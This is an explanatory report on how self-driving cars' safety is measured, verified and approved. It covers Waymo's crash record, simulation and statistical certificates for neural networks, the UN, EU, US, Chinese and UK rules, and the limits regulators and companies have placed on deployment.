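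The results for individual cities are less consistent. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* lists reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes, at 90%. Both sets of figures could be correct, because IIHS also counted crashes without injuries and covered only 2021 to 2024. A local figure can therefore depend heavily on what researchers count.

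Both comparisons show the smallest improvement in rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. IIHS found that Waymo vehicles hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. If needless braking gets some Waymo vehicles rear-ended, it evidently doesn't happen often enough for them to be rear-ended more than human drivers are.

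### What the miles establish about deaths

At the 2013 national rate, there would be about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo had no deaths over that distance, this would barely show that its rate is no higher than the human one. Waymo says it has driven too little for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and includes them in its serious-injury category.

The national rate is also a poor benchmark for a taxi fleet. It includes motorways and country roads, and it counts deaths, whereas a fleet counts how many of its own vehicles were in fatal crashes. A two-car collision that kills one person adds one death to the national total but involves two vehicles. Human drivers may therefore be involved in fatal crashes at a rate higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, in which case Waymo would need somewhat fewer miles to show that it matches them.

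The serious-injury figures are indirect evidence about deaths. If the same share of serious crashes is fatal for Waymo as for human drivers, 95% fewer serious crashes would mean about 95% fewer fatal ones. This is plausible, since the cars don't speed and are never driven drunk. But the serious crashes that remain may be deadlier, because a car that fails to detect a person doesn't brake and may hit them harder than a human driver who brakes late. Three serious crashes are too few to show whether the share that is fatal differs.

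The record also reflects several kinds of sensor, conventional software and people who can advise the car remotely, as well as the neural networks. Quartz (2026) reports the objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. A low crash rate is therefore good evidence about the service, but it doesn't show that Waymo's perception network would be safe in another vehicle or another city.

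### New software

Strictly speaking, a driving record applies only to the software that produced it. After an update, developers can't prove that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. But successive versions share much of their data and design, so discarding the old miles after every update would be too strict. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases and says that splitting them would weaken the statistics.

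Waymo's results have been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a peer-reviewed comparison, made at 7.1 million miles, that found 80% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The current figure is 82%, so later software is unlikely to have been much worse overall. Waymo could still have briefly used a bad release, because its crashes would barely affect the total.

A large fleet can test a new release quickly for common crashes. Waymo reported earlier this year that its cars drive over 4 million miles a week. Over that distance, human drivers would be in about 15 injury crashes and Waymo's cars in about three, so a few weeks are enough to notice if this advantage disappears. To show that a release is in serious crashes no more often than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without one, which would take three and a half weeks. The same test for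 deaths would take 275 million miles, or about 16 months. Few developers would leave their software unchanged for that long, and in each case the new release is already carrying passengers while the evidence is collected.

### Simulated scenarios

Simulation lets developers test software before they release it. They describe a type of situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and vary the distance, speeds and light. The driving software runs in each version, and a program records whether the car stops in time. Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre* describes NVIDIA tools that combine such tests with road driving and monitoring of cars in service, though the tools are not themselves a certification. NVIDIA argues that no test fleet could drive enough to show that critical events occur only once in tens of millions of hours.

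Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The crashes came from real records, so Waymo didn't have to invent the situations. However, they are all crashes that humans had, and a neural network may fail in situations that a human driver would find easy.

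Rare-event sampling reduces the number of simulations needed to estimate a small probability. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian in one encounter out of a million, and only when the road is wet and the pedestrian steps out less than ten metres ahead. These conditions occur in one encounter out of 100,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in one out of ten of those. With ordinary sampling, developers would need about 100 million simulations to see 100 collisions. If they simulate only the dangerous conditions, they need about 1,000. They then multiply the collision rate from those runs by 1/100,000 to get the overall probability.

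In general, developers draw each scenario x with a probability q(x) that favours dangerous cases, although the scenario occurs in traffic with probability p(x). From N simulations they estimate the collision probability as

(1/N)·Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the simulations that end in a collision

The fraction p/q corrects for oversampling dangerous cases. The formula gives the right answer on average if p is correct and q leaves out no scenario in which the car could crash. Both conditions are hard to check. If wet roads with a pedestrian at close range are five times as common as the developers assumed, the true probability of such a collision is also five times as high, and running more simulations will not reveal the error. The estimate also omits crashes in any scenario that nobody described.

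Developers also have to show that the simulated car behaves like the real one. They can replay ordinary recorded drives in the simulator and compare the results, but they have few recordings of the rare situations they most want to study. If the simulator gets the outcome wrong in one scenario in a thousand, its mistakes are a thousand times as common as the collisions in this example. The steering networks that reacted very differently to two similar-looking kinds of artificial fog show how easily such mistakes can arise.

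### Certificates from random samples

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a statistical certificate for neural networks that examiners can run but not inspect. An authority sets an acceptable failure probability δ and a range ε of permitted changes to the input, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer must then show by sampling that the network's failure probability is at most δ.

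The sampling method, RoMA, starts from one image that the network classifies correctly and makes many random changes within ε. For each changed image, it records the network's highest score for a wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score highest. An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for many images of the same kind, such as images with pedestrians, and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for error in the average.

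The method doesn't slow down with network size the way exact verifiers do. On the small ACAS Xu networks, it came within 1% of an exact calculation in less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours. The developer can run it again after an update.

Levy and Perl illustrate the certificate with an emergency braking system and δ = 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, as in aviation. The example is a proof of concept, and they did not certify a deployed system. Hoeffding's inequality shows how far away that would be. To keep the error of an average below t with 99% confidence, a developer needs

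n = ln(100)/(2t²)

images. For t = 10⁻⁹, that is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73,000 years at a million images a second. This calculation even treats δ as a probability per image, whereas a camera takes thousands of images an hour.

Assuming a normal distribution is also risky for such small probabilities. In a normal distribution, about one value in a billion lies more than six standard deviations above the mean. A thousand samples can show that the middle of the distribution looks normal, but they contain almost no information about values that far out. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee fails if the distribution is not normal.

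The larger gap for a pedestrian detector is that gRoMA only examines images that the network classifies correctly. If the network misses a cyclist in the original photograph, the calculation excludes that photograph. The certificate therefore bounds how often glare or noise makes the network change a right answer, but not how often the network misses people. It also doesn't cover inputs outside ε, for which Levy and Perl rely on a monitor in the car.

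### The dispute over averages

Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), an organisation of US state road-safety offices. Smart Cities Dive quotes him as asking for self-driving cars to be judged on consistent data over millions of miles instead of reactions to a single incident or viral video. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he adds that people expect these cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

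Supporters of this view also have a strong argument against formal verification, which is that each proof so far covers one property that someone thought of. Passengers would learn little about their risk from a proof that a manufacturer's detector gives the same answer in a mirrored image. They learn much more from an 82% reduction in injury crashes, whatever caused it.

Critics reply that an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose Waymo's cars had ten times as many injury crashes as human drivers in a condition that makes up a thousandth of their miles. Over the whole record, that would mean about ten crashes where human drivers would have had one. The overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%, and nobody would notice the problem from the total. Dividing the data by condition helps only with common conditions. Waymo's record provides almost no evidence about snow, for example,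 because its current cities get hardly any. Waymo also can't adjust its comparison for time of day, because the human mileage figures don't record it.

The second objection is that the evidence comes too late. A company can test a release beforehand with a human behind the wheel, but the human is there to prevent the crashes the company would need to count. Developers have to work out, usually in simulation, what the car would have done without the intervention. Waymo agrees that its crash statistics can't show in advance that a release is safe enough. It uses a safety case to argue that the release is safe enough, and some authorities require one by law.

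For the streets where Waymo already drives, the crash record is much stronger evidence than any existing proof. Formal verification is more useful for rare conditions that people can define. In Prebet and colleagues' car-following network, it exposed dangers that the simulated test runs had missed. No proof or crash record exists for a camera network in its first snowfall, so developers have only simulation, test drives and a limited operational design domain.

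### How much safer is safe enough?

Even with perfect data, someone has to decide what a fleet must achieve. The lowest standard in common use is the average human driver. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes in the US. A stricter standard would exclude those crashes but count the same miles, which gives a limit of 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 470 million miles without a death to show that it meets this limit.

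Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation of crash victims and their relatives, wants a much stricter rule, which its policy counsel Marco Conner explains in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*. A fleet would have to be at least ten times as safe as human drivers on average, and no less safe than them in any single operational design domain. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 19 times fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers, but only about 5.6 times fewer with any injury, so whether they meet the tenfold requirement depends on which crashes are counted.

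The second condition addresses the problem with averages, but it multiplies the miles needed. In each domain, a fleet would have to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to meet it for injuries, and roughly 275 million miles without a death to meet it for deaths. The total also depends on how finely regulators divide the domains. If rain at night in one city counted as its own domain, even Waymo would probably lack the data.

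Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours is stricter still. At an average of 25 mph, human drivers cause about 270 deaths per billion hours. Levy and Perl argue that no calculation can determine which of these limits is right, and that authorities should set one publicly before anyone tests the system.

A strict limit also has a drawback, because people keep dying in crashes while developers work towards it. Waymo cites another RAND study, which compared deploying cars that are only slightly safer than humans with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that deploying early prevented more harm in its model. That conclusion applies only if the early cars really are slightly safer, and confirming a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

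## How are self-driving vehicles approved without a proof?

To decide whether a driverless car may go on sale, authorities increasingly judge the manufacturer's written argument that its automated driving is safe. They have no proof to examine, and they can't wait for 275 million miles of driving without a death. For most other parts of a car, they compare the product with a measurable limit.

### From tested parts to a judged argument

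In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a new model of car needs type approval, which is an authority's permission to sell it. Traditionally, the authority or a laboratory working for it tests the parts one at a time. A headlamp must throw enough light on the road without shining too much into oncoming drivers' eyes, and anyone with the right instruments can check both. Once a lamp or a tyre has its own approval, carmakers can fit it to different models without repeating the tests.

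In October 2026, the UK government and its Vehicle Certification Agency considered whether a supplier could get separate approval for an automated driving system, as it can for a headlamp. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulation, they expected fewer repeated assessments but found that the requirements are difficult to split between supplier and carmaker and that legal responsibility is unclear. Unlike a headlamp, a perception network has no requirements of its own, only those that engineers derive from the behaviour of the whole car.

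The United Nations working party on automated vehicles, known as GRVA, debated early on what to require of neural networks. GlobalAutoRegs records that at its ninth session, the Russian expert argued that regulators should not write design requirements for artificial intelligence, because it is software and therefore a design feature. He added that nobody could verify the performance of such systems, and suggested addressing the risks in an audit. *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2022) reports that in September 2022 the French expert stressed that authorities must be able to check that these systems work properly. The rules that followed are closer to the Russian position.

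Manufacturers can't use the new safety case method for everything. In January 2026, GRVA approved a proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Screening for ADS vehicles* (2026), to delete draft provisions that would have let them use it to demonstrate a driverless vehicle's stability. The existing braking and stability regulations still cover stability in a skid, and the safety case covers pedestrian detection.

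### The United Nations rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted identical rules in two forms, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. They cover automated driving systems but not driver assistance. There are two versions because countries belong to two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, one member's approval lets a vehicle be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition.

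Both versions have five main elements.

| Element | What the manufacturer must do | What this can reveal about a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run audited safety procedures from development to the end of service | How carefully people chose the data and checked the results |
| Credible testing | Combine simulation, test track and road, and show that the simulations can be trusted | How often the network failed in the scenarios tested |
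| Safety case | Present claims, arguments and evidence that no unreasonable risk remains | As much as the evidence supports |
| Monitoring in service | Watch the fleet, investigate safety-relevant events and report them | Failures that nobody foresaw, once they have happened |
| Data recorder | Store safety-relevant data in a standard format | What the system did before a crash, but not necessarily why |

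Much of this concerns the company rather than the car. For example, GlobalAutoRegs lists the organisation's structure, commitment to safety and staff competence among the points for an authority to check when it examines the safety management system. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules explained that the rules rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

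The January draft of the rules sets a performance standard that requires a system to be "free from unreasonable safety risks" and as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" (Consumer Reports, 2026). The US law firm Sidley quotes more specific clauses in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. The system's driving "shall not cause a collision", it must "detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to driving, and if it cannot avoid a collision, it must aim to make it less severe. Sidley adds that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements and prescribes no technology.

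The rules therefore appear to set no requirements specific to neural networks. The draft did include a statement on the use of artificial intelligence, and associations of carmakers and suppliers asked in December 2025 for it to be clarified, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025). But Japan later proposed discussing possible requirements for end-to-end systems, which suggests that there are none yet. The clause on detecting objects does not solve the problem of defining a pedestrian.

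Regulators can define "competent and careful" precisely for some situations. UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, includes a model driver for the case in which another car cuts in. This driver needs 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. An engineer can calculate which collisions such a driver would avoid and require the system to avoid them too. The model works with distances and speeds, like the formulas of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and does not cover how the car recognises the other vehicle.

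The new rules cover far too many situations for one such model. A proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls the human driver a "general concept" and leaves each manufacturer to explain how it applies the concept. A manufacturer may compare its system with data on real drivers, a model driver or a description of good behaviour, and the guidance doesn't presume that any of these is better. Two manufacturers can therefore meet the same legal standard by different measures. Consumer Reports objects that the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria, because manufacturers could not certify compliance and regulators could not check it.

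In September 2026, the UK submitted a list of inconsistencies in Regulation No. 185, including requirements with no specific provision for assessing them and assessments with no corresponding requirement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK asked whether to align the assessment section, simplify it or remove it. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the International Automobile Federation (FIA) calls the rules the beginning of a framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology, which seems right.

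### When do the rules take effect?

Press reports from June disagree about when the rules will enter into force. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News) reported that this was expected in roughly one month. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (AFP, in The Straits Times, 2026) cited GRVA's secretary, François Guichard, who gave January 2027.

The formal notice for Regulation No. 185 supports Guichard. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. The regulation will enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the 62 members (at least 13) object. This is unlikely, because more than half of the members voted in June, all in favour. The report of "one month" may have confused entry into force with the notice, which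 came five weeks after the vote.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has no comparable date. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, explains that the vote itself establishes such a regulation, and each country then decides through its own procedures whether to adopt all or part of it. Manufacturers in the United States therefore have no duty under it today.

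### Europe's own regulation and the problem of opacity

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles. It combines an assessment of the manufacturer's safety management with tests in traffic scenarios and in-service reporting. The 2022 text suggests, as an indication, that a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation could be acceptable, though manufacturers may justify another measure.

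That is 100 deaths per billion hours, compared with about 270 for American drivers at an average of 25 mph. To show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit, a fleet would have to drive 30 million hours without a death. At the same average speed, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times Waymo's total. No manufacturer can do this before its first sale. A safety case can use the limit as a target, but it still has to rely on indirect evidence that the car will meet it.

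In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) examines how this regulation deals with systems that authorities can't fully inspect. He starts from the sociologist Jenna Burrell's three sources of opacity: companies keep their algorithms secret, most people lack the skills to read them, and machine learning produces models that even experts find hard to interpret. Eriksson adds a fourth, behaviour that emerges only when a system operates in an open physical environment, so that a car that behaves well in every laboratory test can still do something unexpected at a junction full of cyclists.

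He finds that the regulation responds by limiting driving to an operational design domain, testing the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead of the mechanisms of its components, and moving much of the scrutiny to public roads and the period after sale. Approval never resolves the uncertainty, so in his view the public become subjects in a laboratory that keeps growing.

This is a fair description of the evidence on deaths, which can only accumulate once the cars are in use. "Laboratory" may suggest more recklessness than the record supports, since a developer can restrict the first cars to a few streets and supervise them closely. Opacity is only part of the difficulty. Even if a company published every weight and an expert could explain each one, the authority would know how the network separates pedestrians from lamp posts but would still lack a complete statement of which images contain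 a pedestrian.

Monitoring after sale can work faster if it doesn't wait for crashes. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on indicators such as following distance, which it tested on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American study of ordinary drivers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, following distance scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, which means that, given one recording of each, it would pick out the crash about 88% of the time. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so tracking them should reveal a bad software release sooner. But a car usually calculates such distances from its own perception, so if it never detects a pedestrian, it may pass half a metre from her and record nothing unusual.

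### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers don't need federal approval before they sell a car. They certify that it meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA investigates defects and can order recalls afterwards. Federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective, as Sidley notes, but no such standard exists for automated driving.

A rule that a car must "detect and respond to objects" is hard to turn into an objective standard, so no such standard exists for certifying cars. A driverless car that meets the existing standards for brakes, lamps and crash protection can therefore go on sale without any federal assessment of how well it drives. Some states, including California, partly fill this gap by requiring permits.

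Perception can be tested objectively, although such a test is not a complete specification. For example, an examiner can move a dummy into a car's path at a set speed and see whether the car stops. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported one. Such a test would exclude poor detectors, but it would cover a finite number of situations, and a manufacturer could train its network on exactly those.

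NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance. It opened a public consultation on 31 July 2026 that is due to run for a year, and GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases, verification and remote assistance among the possible chapters. Consumer Reports wants independent experts to assess any safety case. It warns that the case could otherwise become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough.

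### China and the United Kingdom

China published GB 44721:2026, a mandatory standard for vehicles at Levels 3 and 4, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. Under the standard, for example, if a human who is supposed to take over fails to do so, the car must bring itself to a safe condition and be able to change lanes on the way. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that China's representative told GRVA that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions. More detail makes the vehicle's required behaviour easier to check.

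In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a separate authorisation before a vehicle counts as self-driving. The government must set safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The UN rules use nearly the same phrase. The Act also makes a company answerable for how an authorised vehicle drives, so the law can settle who is responsible when a network fails without specifying the network.

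### Japan and the Netherlands on regulating the network

GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working groups began a second phase of work in October 2026, with at least two rounds of amendments planned. Two of the proposals submitted that month directly concern neural networks.

Japan wants to examine end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan thinks they can respond flexibly to traffic and have less need for expensive detailed maps. It is concerned that people have little insight into how the model decides, that the model's behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may not find the cause of an accident. Japan proposes to identify the issues first, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules.

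In May 2026, SAE International proposed clarifying what happens when a car crashes during testing for approval. The proposed wording, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require the manufacturer to analyse the root cause and, if the driving system contributed, show how it has dealt with the causes. After the Tempe crash, investigators could point to the rule that discarded a woman's earlier positions. A system built as a single network may have no such rule. The manufacturer can add similar scenes to the training data and show that the new version stops in the same situation, but this doesn't explain why the old version crashed.

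Japan's approach could lead to a partial specification. For example, regulators might require every end-to-end system to output the positions of the objects it has detected, so that a guard or an investigator could use them. Japan has not proposed this. The requirement would give authorities positions in metres to check, although the system's planned path might not depend on them.

The Netherlands proposes to regulate the organisation through an AI management system, which would cover how a company handles data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors models in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the system would rely on organisational processes instead of technical requirements, and would avoid both special test procedures for AI and renewed approval of updated models. The approach resembles aviation's learning assurance, except that in aviation the weights stay fixed after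 approval.

Dropping renewed approval is the riskier part of the Dutch idea, because evidence about one version doesn't automatically apply to the next. According to GlobalAutoRegs, even the carmakers' association OICA supported in 2022 the view that new versions of AI software relevant to type approval need approval. But waiting for approval may delay the repair of a dangerous fault. It would make most sense to let the authority inspect the company's test results for each release and stop a release quickly if needed.

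### Tesla's supervised system

The most disputed approval in Europe is for a system that is not legally self-driving. Tesla Assisted Driving, sold until October 2026 as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, accelerates and brakes on many kinds of road, but the driver must always watch and remains legally responsible. It therefore counts as driver assistance and falls under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), not Regulation No 185. The authority has to judge whether the system and an attentive driver are safe together, which is an easier standard for the network to meet than driving safely alone.

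The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted the first approval on 10 April 2026 after 18 months of testing. It used Article 39 of the EU's approval law, which allows exceptions for new technology that existing rules don't fully cover. *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (SicurAUTO.it, 2026) reports that eleven other countries had recognised the approval by early December. A committee of national experts may vote on 15 December on extending it to the whole EU. The extension needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. Germany has said it will support the proposal, which would make 13 votes if all twelve countries that allow the system also supported it. Recognising the Dutch approval doesn't oblige a country to vote for the extension. If the committee rejects the proposal, the Dutch approval must end within six months.

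The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels non-profit, opposes the extension. In April, in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), it criticised the prospect of a closed committee allowing hands-off driving in cities based on one national approval, and it repeated its opposition on 1 December in a *Q&A* (2026). According to SicurAUTO.it, ETSC's main objections are that RDW has not published its test criteria or results, the safety data are insufficient, and some functions break international rules. ETSC would prefer to develop Regulation No. 171 through the UN's open procedure. An earlier Article 39 approval, for Ford's BlueCruise, covered only certain motorways.

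RDW answers that the system is driver assistance, not self-driving. According to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*, the Dutch said in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with it "without any relevant incidents". American drivers would have around eleven reported injuries over that distance (about 15 million miles) at the 2013 rate. The record is good if "relevant" includes every injury, but nobody outside can judge this without a definition. The record also reflects the system and its drivers together, so it doesn't show how often the drivers had to prevent a crash.

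Much of the public dispute concerns rules that are easy to write down. Sweden's transport administration objected that drivers could set the car to exceed the speed limit, and Tesla agreed with Germany to reduce the permitted excess from as much as 50% to 10%. France raised similar concerns about speeding and driver attention, and began its own tests with two cars in September, according to Fakti.bg's *EU postpones discussion on Tesla's Autopilot*. Governments can negotiate a precise limit on speeding, but they have no comparable rule for how reliably the network must recognise a cyclist. They therefore depend on test results, which RDW has kept private in this case.

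### What can a safety case carry?

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car will not drive into the vehicle ahead. The case for this claim might rest on the guard from the earlier example, which keeps a safe distance if perception reports every vehicle in the lane from at least 62 metres away. The manufacturer has a proof that the guard works under this condition, but only test evidence that perception meets it.

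If the network detects the vehicle correctly in all of 100,000 independent test encounters, its true failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. At 100 encounters an hour, that bound still allows about one failure every 330 hours. To reach the EU's indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the manufacturer must argue that no more than one failure in 30,000 kills someone. It can point out that the network usually detects the vehicle a moment later, that radar may notice what the camera missed, and that many collisions would be mild. These arguments may be reasonable, but each needs its own evidence, and the calculation is wrong if the camera and radar tend to fail together.

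The case also assumes that the test encounters resemble those on the road, and only expert judgement can support that assumption. The proof about the guard doesn't make up for a weakness in it, but a reader who sees a theorem in one chapter may trust the next chapter more than its test data justify.

Safety cases have failed before for reasons unrelated to neural networks. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that its safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. An independent reader looking for what could go wrong might have found those hazards, which supports Consumer Reports' demand for independent assessment.

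Unlike a proof about a network, a safety case can cover the whole service, including maintenance, remote staff and the decision to stop driving in heavy snow. It can also state which assumptions, if found to be false, would make the manufacturer withdraw the car. For perception, the manufacturer would publish a maximum rate of missed pedestrians before launch, measure the actual rate in service with sensors or reviewers that don't depend on the same network, and restrict the car's operation if the rate exceeds that maximum. With these commitments, tests can support permission to operate in a limited domain, which the authority can reduce or revoke, but they can't show that the network will recognise every pedestrian.

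## What has the gap cost deployment?

In November 2026, Waymo took its taxis off freeways throughout the United States. Earlier that year, Mercedes-Benz dropped its eyes-off driving system from its newest cars, and driverless taxis are still rare in Europe. Few such restrictions are clearly costs of the lack of proof about neural networks. To count as one, a restriction would have to shrink or disappear once someone had written a formal specification and proved that the network meets it.

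### Limits with a stated reason

EASA cites the lack of accepted assurance techniques as one reason for keeping learned components out of aircraft functions at levels A and B. An accepted method of proof would remove that reason. The resulting loss is harder to state because aircraft already fly safely with conventional software at these levels. It lies mostly in products that nobody has built, such as an airliner that lands by camera without a pilot watching. In rail, operators of driverless metros pay for platform doors or fences, and driverless trains do not run on most open lines. The gap explains only part of this, because signalling, labour agreements and the age of the trains also limit where driverless trains run.

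No rule bars neural networks in cars from any integrity level. Instead, developers and authorities restrict where, when and how fast the whole vehicle may drive, and recall documents sometimes record why. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Waymo imposed this limit because of a fault in the driving system. A proof might have exposed the fault, since people can write the rule "stop before water you may not be able to cross". But a car that obeys it still has to judge the depth of the water from images.

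The same pattern occurred on freeways, on a larger scale. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes closed for construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that either gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and began to resume it on 25 June, after updating the software. In November, California barred the cars from its freeways after further incidents in construction zones, and Waymo then halted freeway driving nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Engineers could specify how to rank hazards, and perhaps prove that the planner follows the ranking. But they have no definition of a construction zone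 in pixels, so the part of the restriction due to recognition failures is probably the best-documented case of the gap limiting deployment on public roads.

Other limits on where robotaxis operate are less closely linked to neural networks. On 28 January 2026, Waymo asked to extend its Californian service to new areas, including San Diego, and to use a new vehicle. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2026) approved the request on 14 August, six and a half months later. The state's vehicle department had already approved the expansion when Waymo told CBS News that it expected its first San Diego riders in mid-2026. The service there opened on 1 September (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). The wait for permission may therefore have delayed the opening by about two months. The commission approved a passenger safety plan, and a proof about a network might not have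 made it decide any faster. Any taxi company also needs depots, staff and customers before it opens in a new city.

Caps on vehicle numbers have done little to limit deployment so far. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, as adopted in 2022, covered only small series, which for passenger cars means at most 1,500 of one type a year. The cap plausibly reflects caution about systems that authorities can't fully check, but no driverless fleet in Europe has come near it. American law lets a manufacturer sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year that are exempt from a safety standard, for example because they have no steering wheel. That cap is older than self-driving cars and is unrelated to neural networks.

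### Why did Mercedes-Benz withdraw its Level 3 system?

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was one of the first Level 3 systems carmakers offered, and it let drivers look away from the road until the car prompted them to take over. According to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), it worked at up to 95 km/h on motorways in dense traffic and good weather. The American version cost $2,500 a year and worked only in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), on certain highways in California and Nevada, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. EVMagz adds that it needed another vehicle to follow.

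In early 2026, Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, out of the updated S-Class and offered a more widely usable system that the driver must supervise. The company told WardsAuto that it had reassessed the value to customers and American regulation, which requires Level 3 certification state by state. EVMagz, citing Handelsblatt, lists high cost, technical complexity and limited demand as reasons. Movemnt's *BMW and Mercedes scrap plans for Level 3 autonomy* attributes both carmakers' decisions to regulation and weak demand. BMW's newer supervised system allows hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h and costs a fraction of what its Level 3 system did, according to S&P Global Mobility (2026).

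None of these accounts mentions neural networks or proof. Drive Pilot had its approval in Germany, so state-by-state certification can't explain its withdrawal there. The UN rule for such systems has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h since January 2023, so the law did not require Mercedes-Benz to stop at 95.

Braking distance may be one reason for the limits. Braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 27 metres to stop from 40 mph, 58 metres from 95 km/h and 109 metres from 130 km/h. At 130 km/h, perception must therefore recognise a stationary obstacle from about twice as far away as at 95 km/h, when the obstacle covers far fewer pixels. Following another vehicle in dense traffic also makes the task easier, because the car ahead has just driven over the same piece of road. The limits seem designed to keep perception within conditions that engineers could test thoroughly. They also made the product less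 useful, which partly explains the "limited demand". Few people will pay $2,500 a year for a system that lets them look away from the road only in traffic jams and good weather, but that is little evidence of how many would pay for one that works at full motorway speed.

Hardware is the rival explanation for Level 3's troubles. WardsAuto reports that moving from the new supervised system to Level 3 will mainly require duplicate steering, braking and power supplies. Verifying the network would not remove this expense, because a steering motor could still fail. Mercedes-Benz still plans a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h), and according to the IEA, China granted its first local permits for two Level 3 models in 2025. Level 3's troubles have several causes, probably including the verification gap, though nobody involved has said so.

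### Duplicate equipment and repeated tests

A second driving program is a more direct cost of the gap than a second steering motor, because it guards against the network's mistakes rather than broken parts. In *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Soares describes a version of the S-Class for future robotaxis that, like the CLA, has a second program. If engineers could prove that the network always drives safely, they could drop this program and the computing power it uses. NVIDIA doesn't publish how much that would save.

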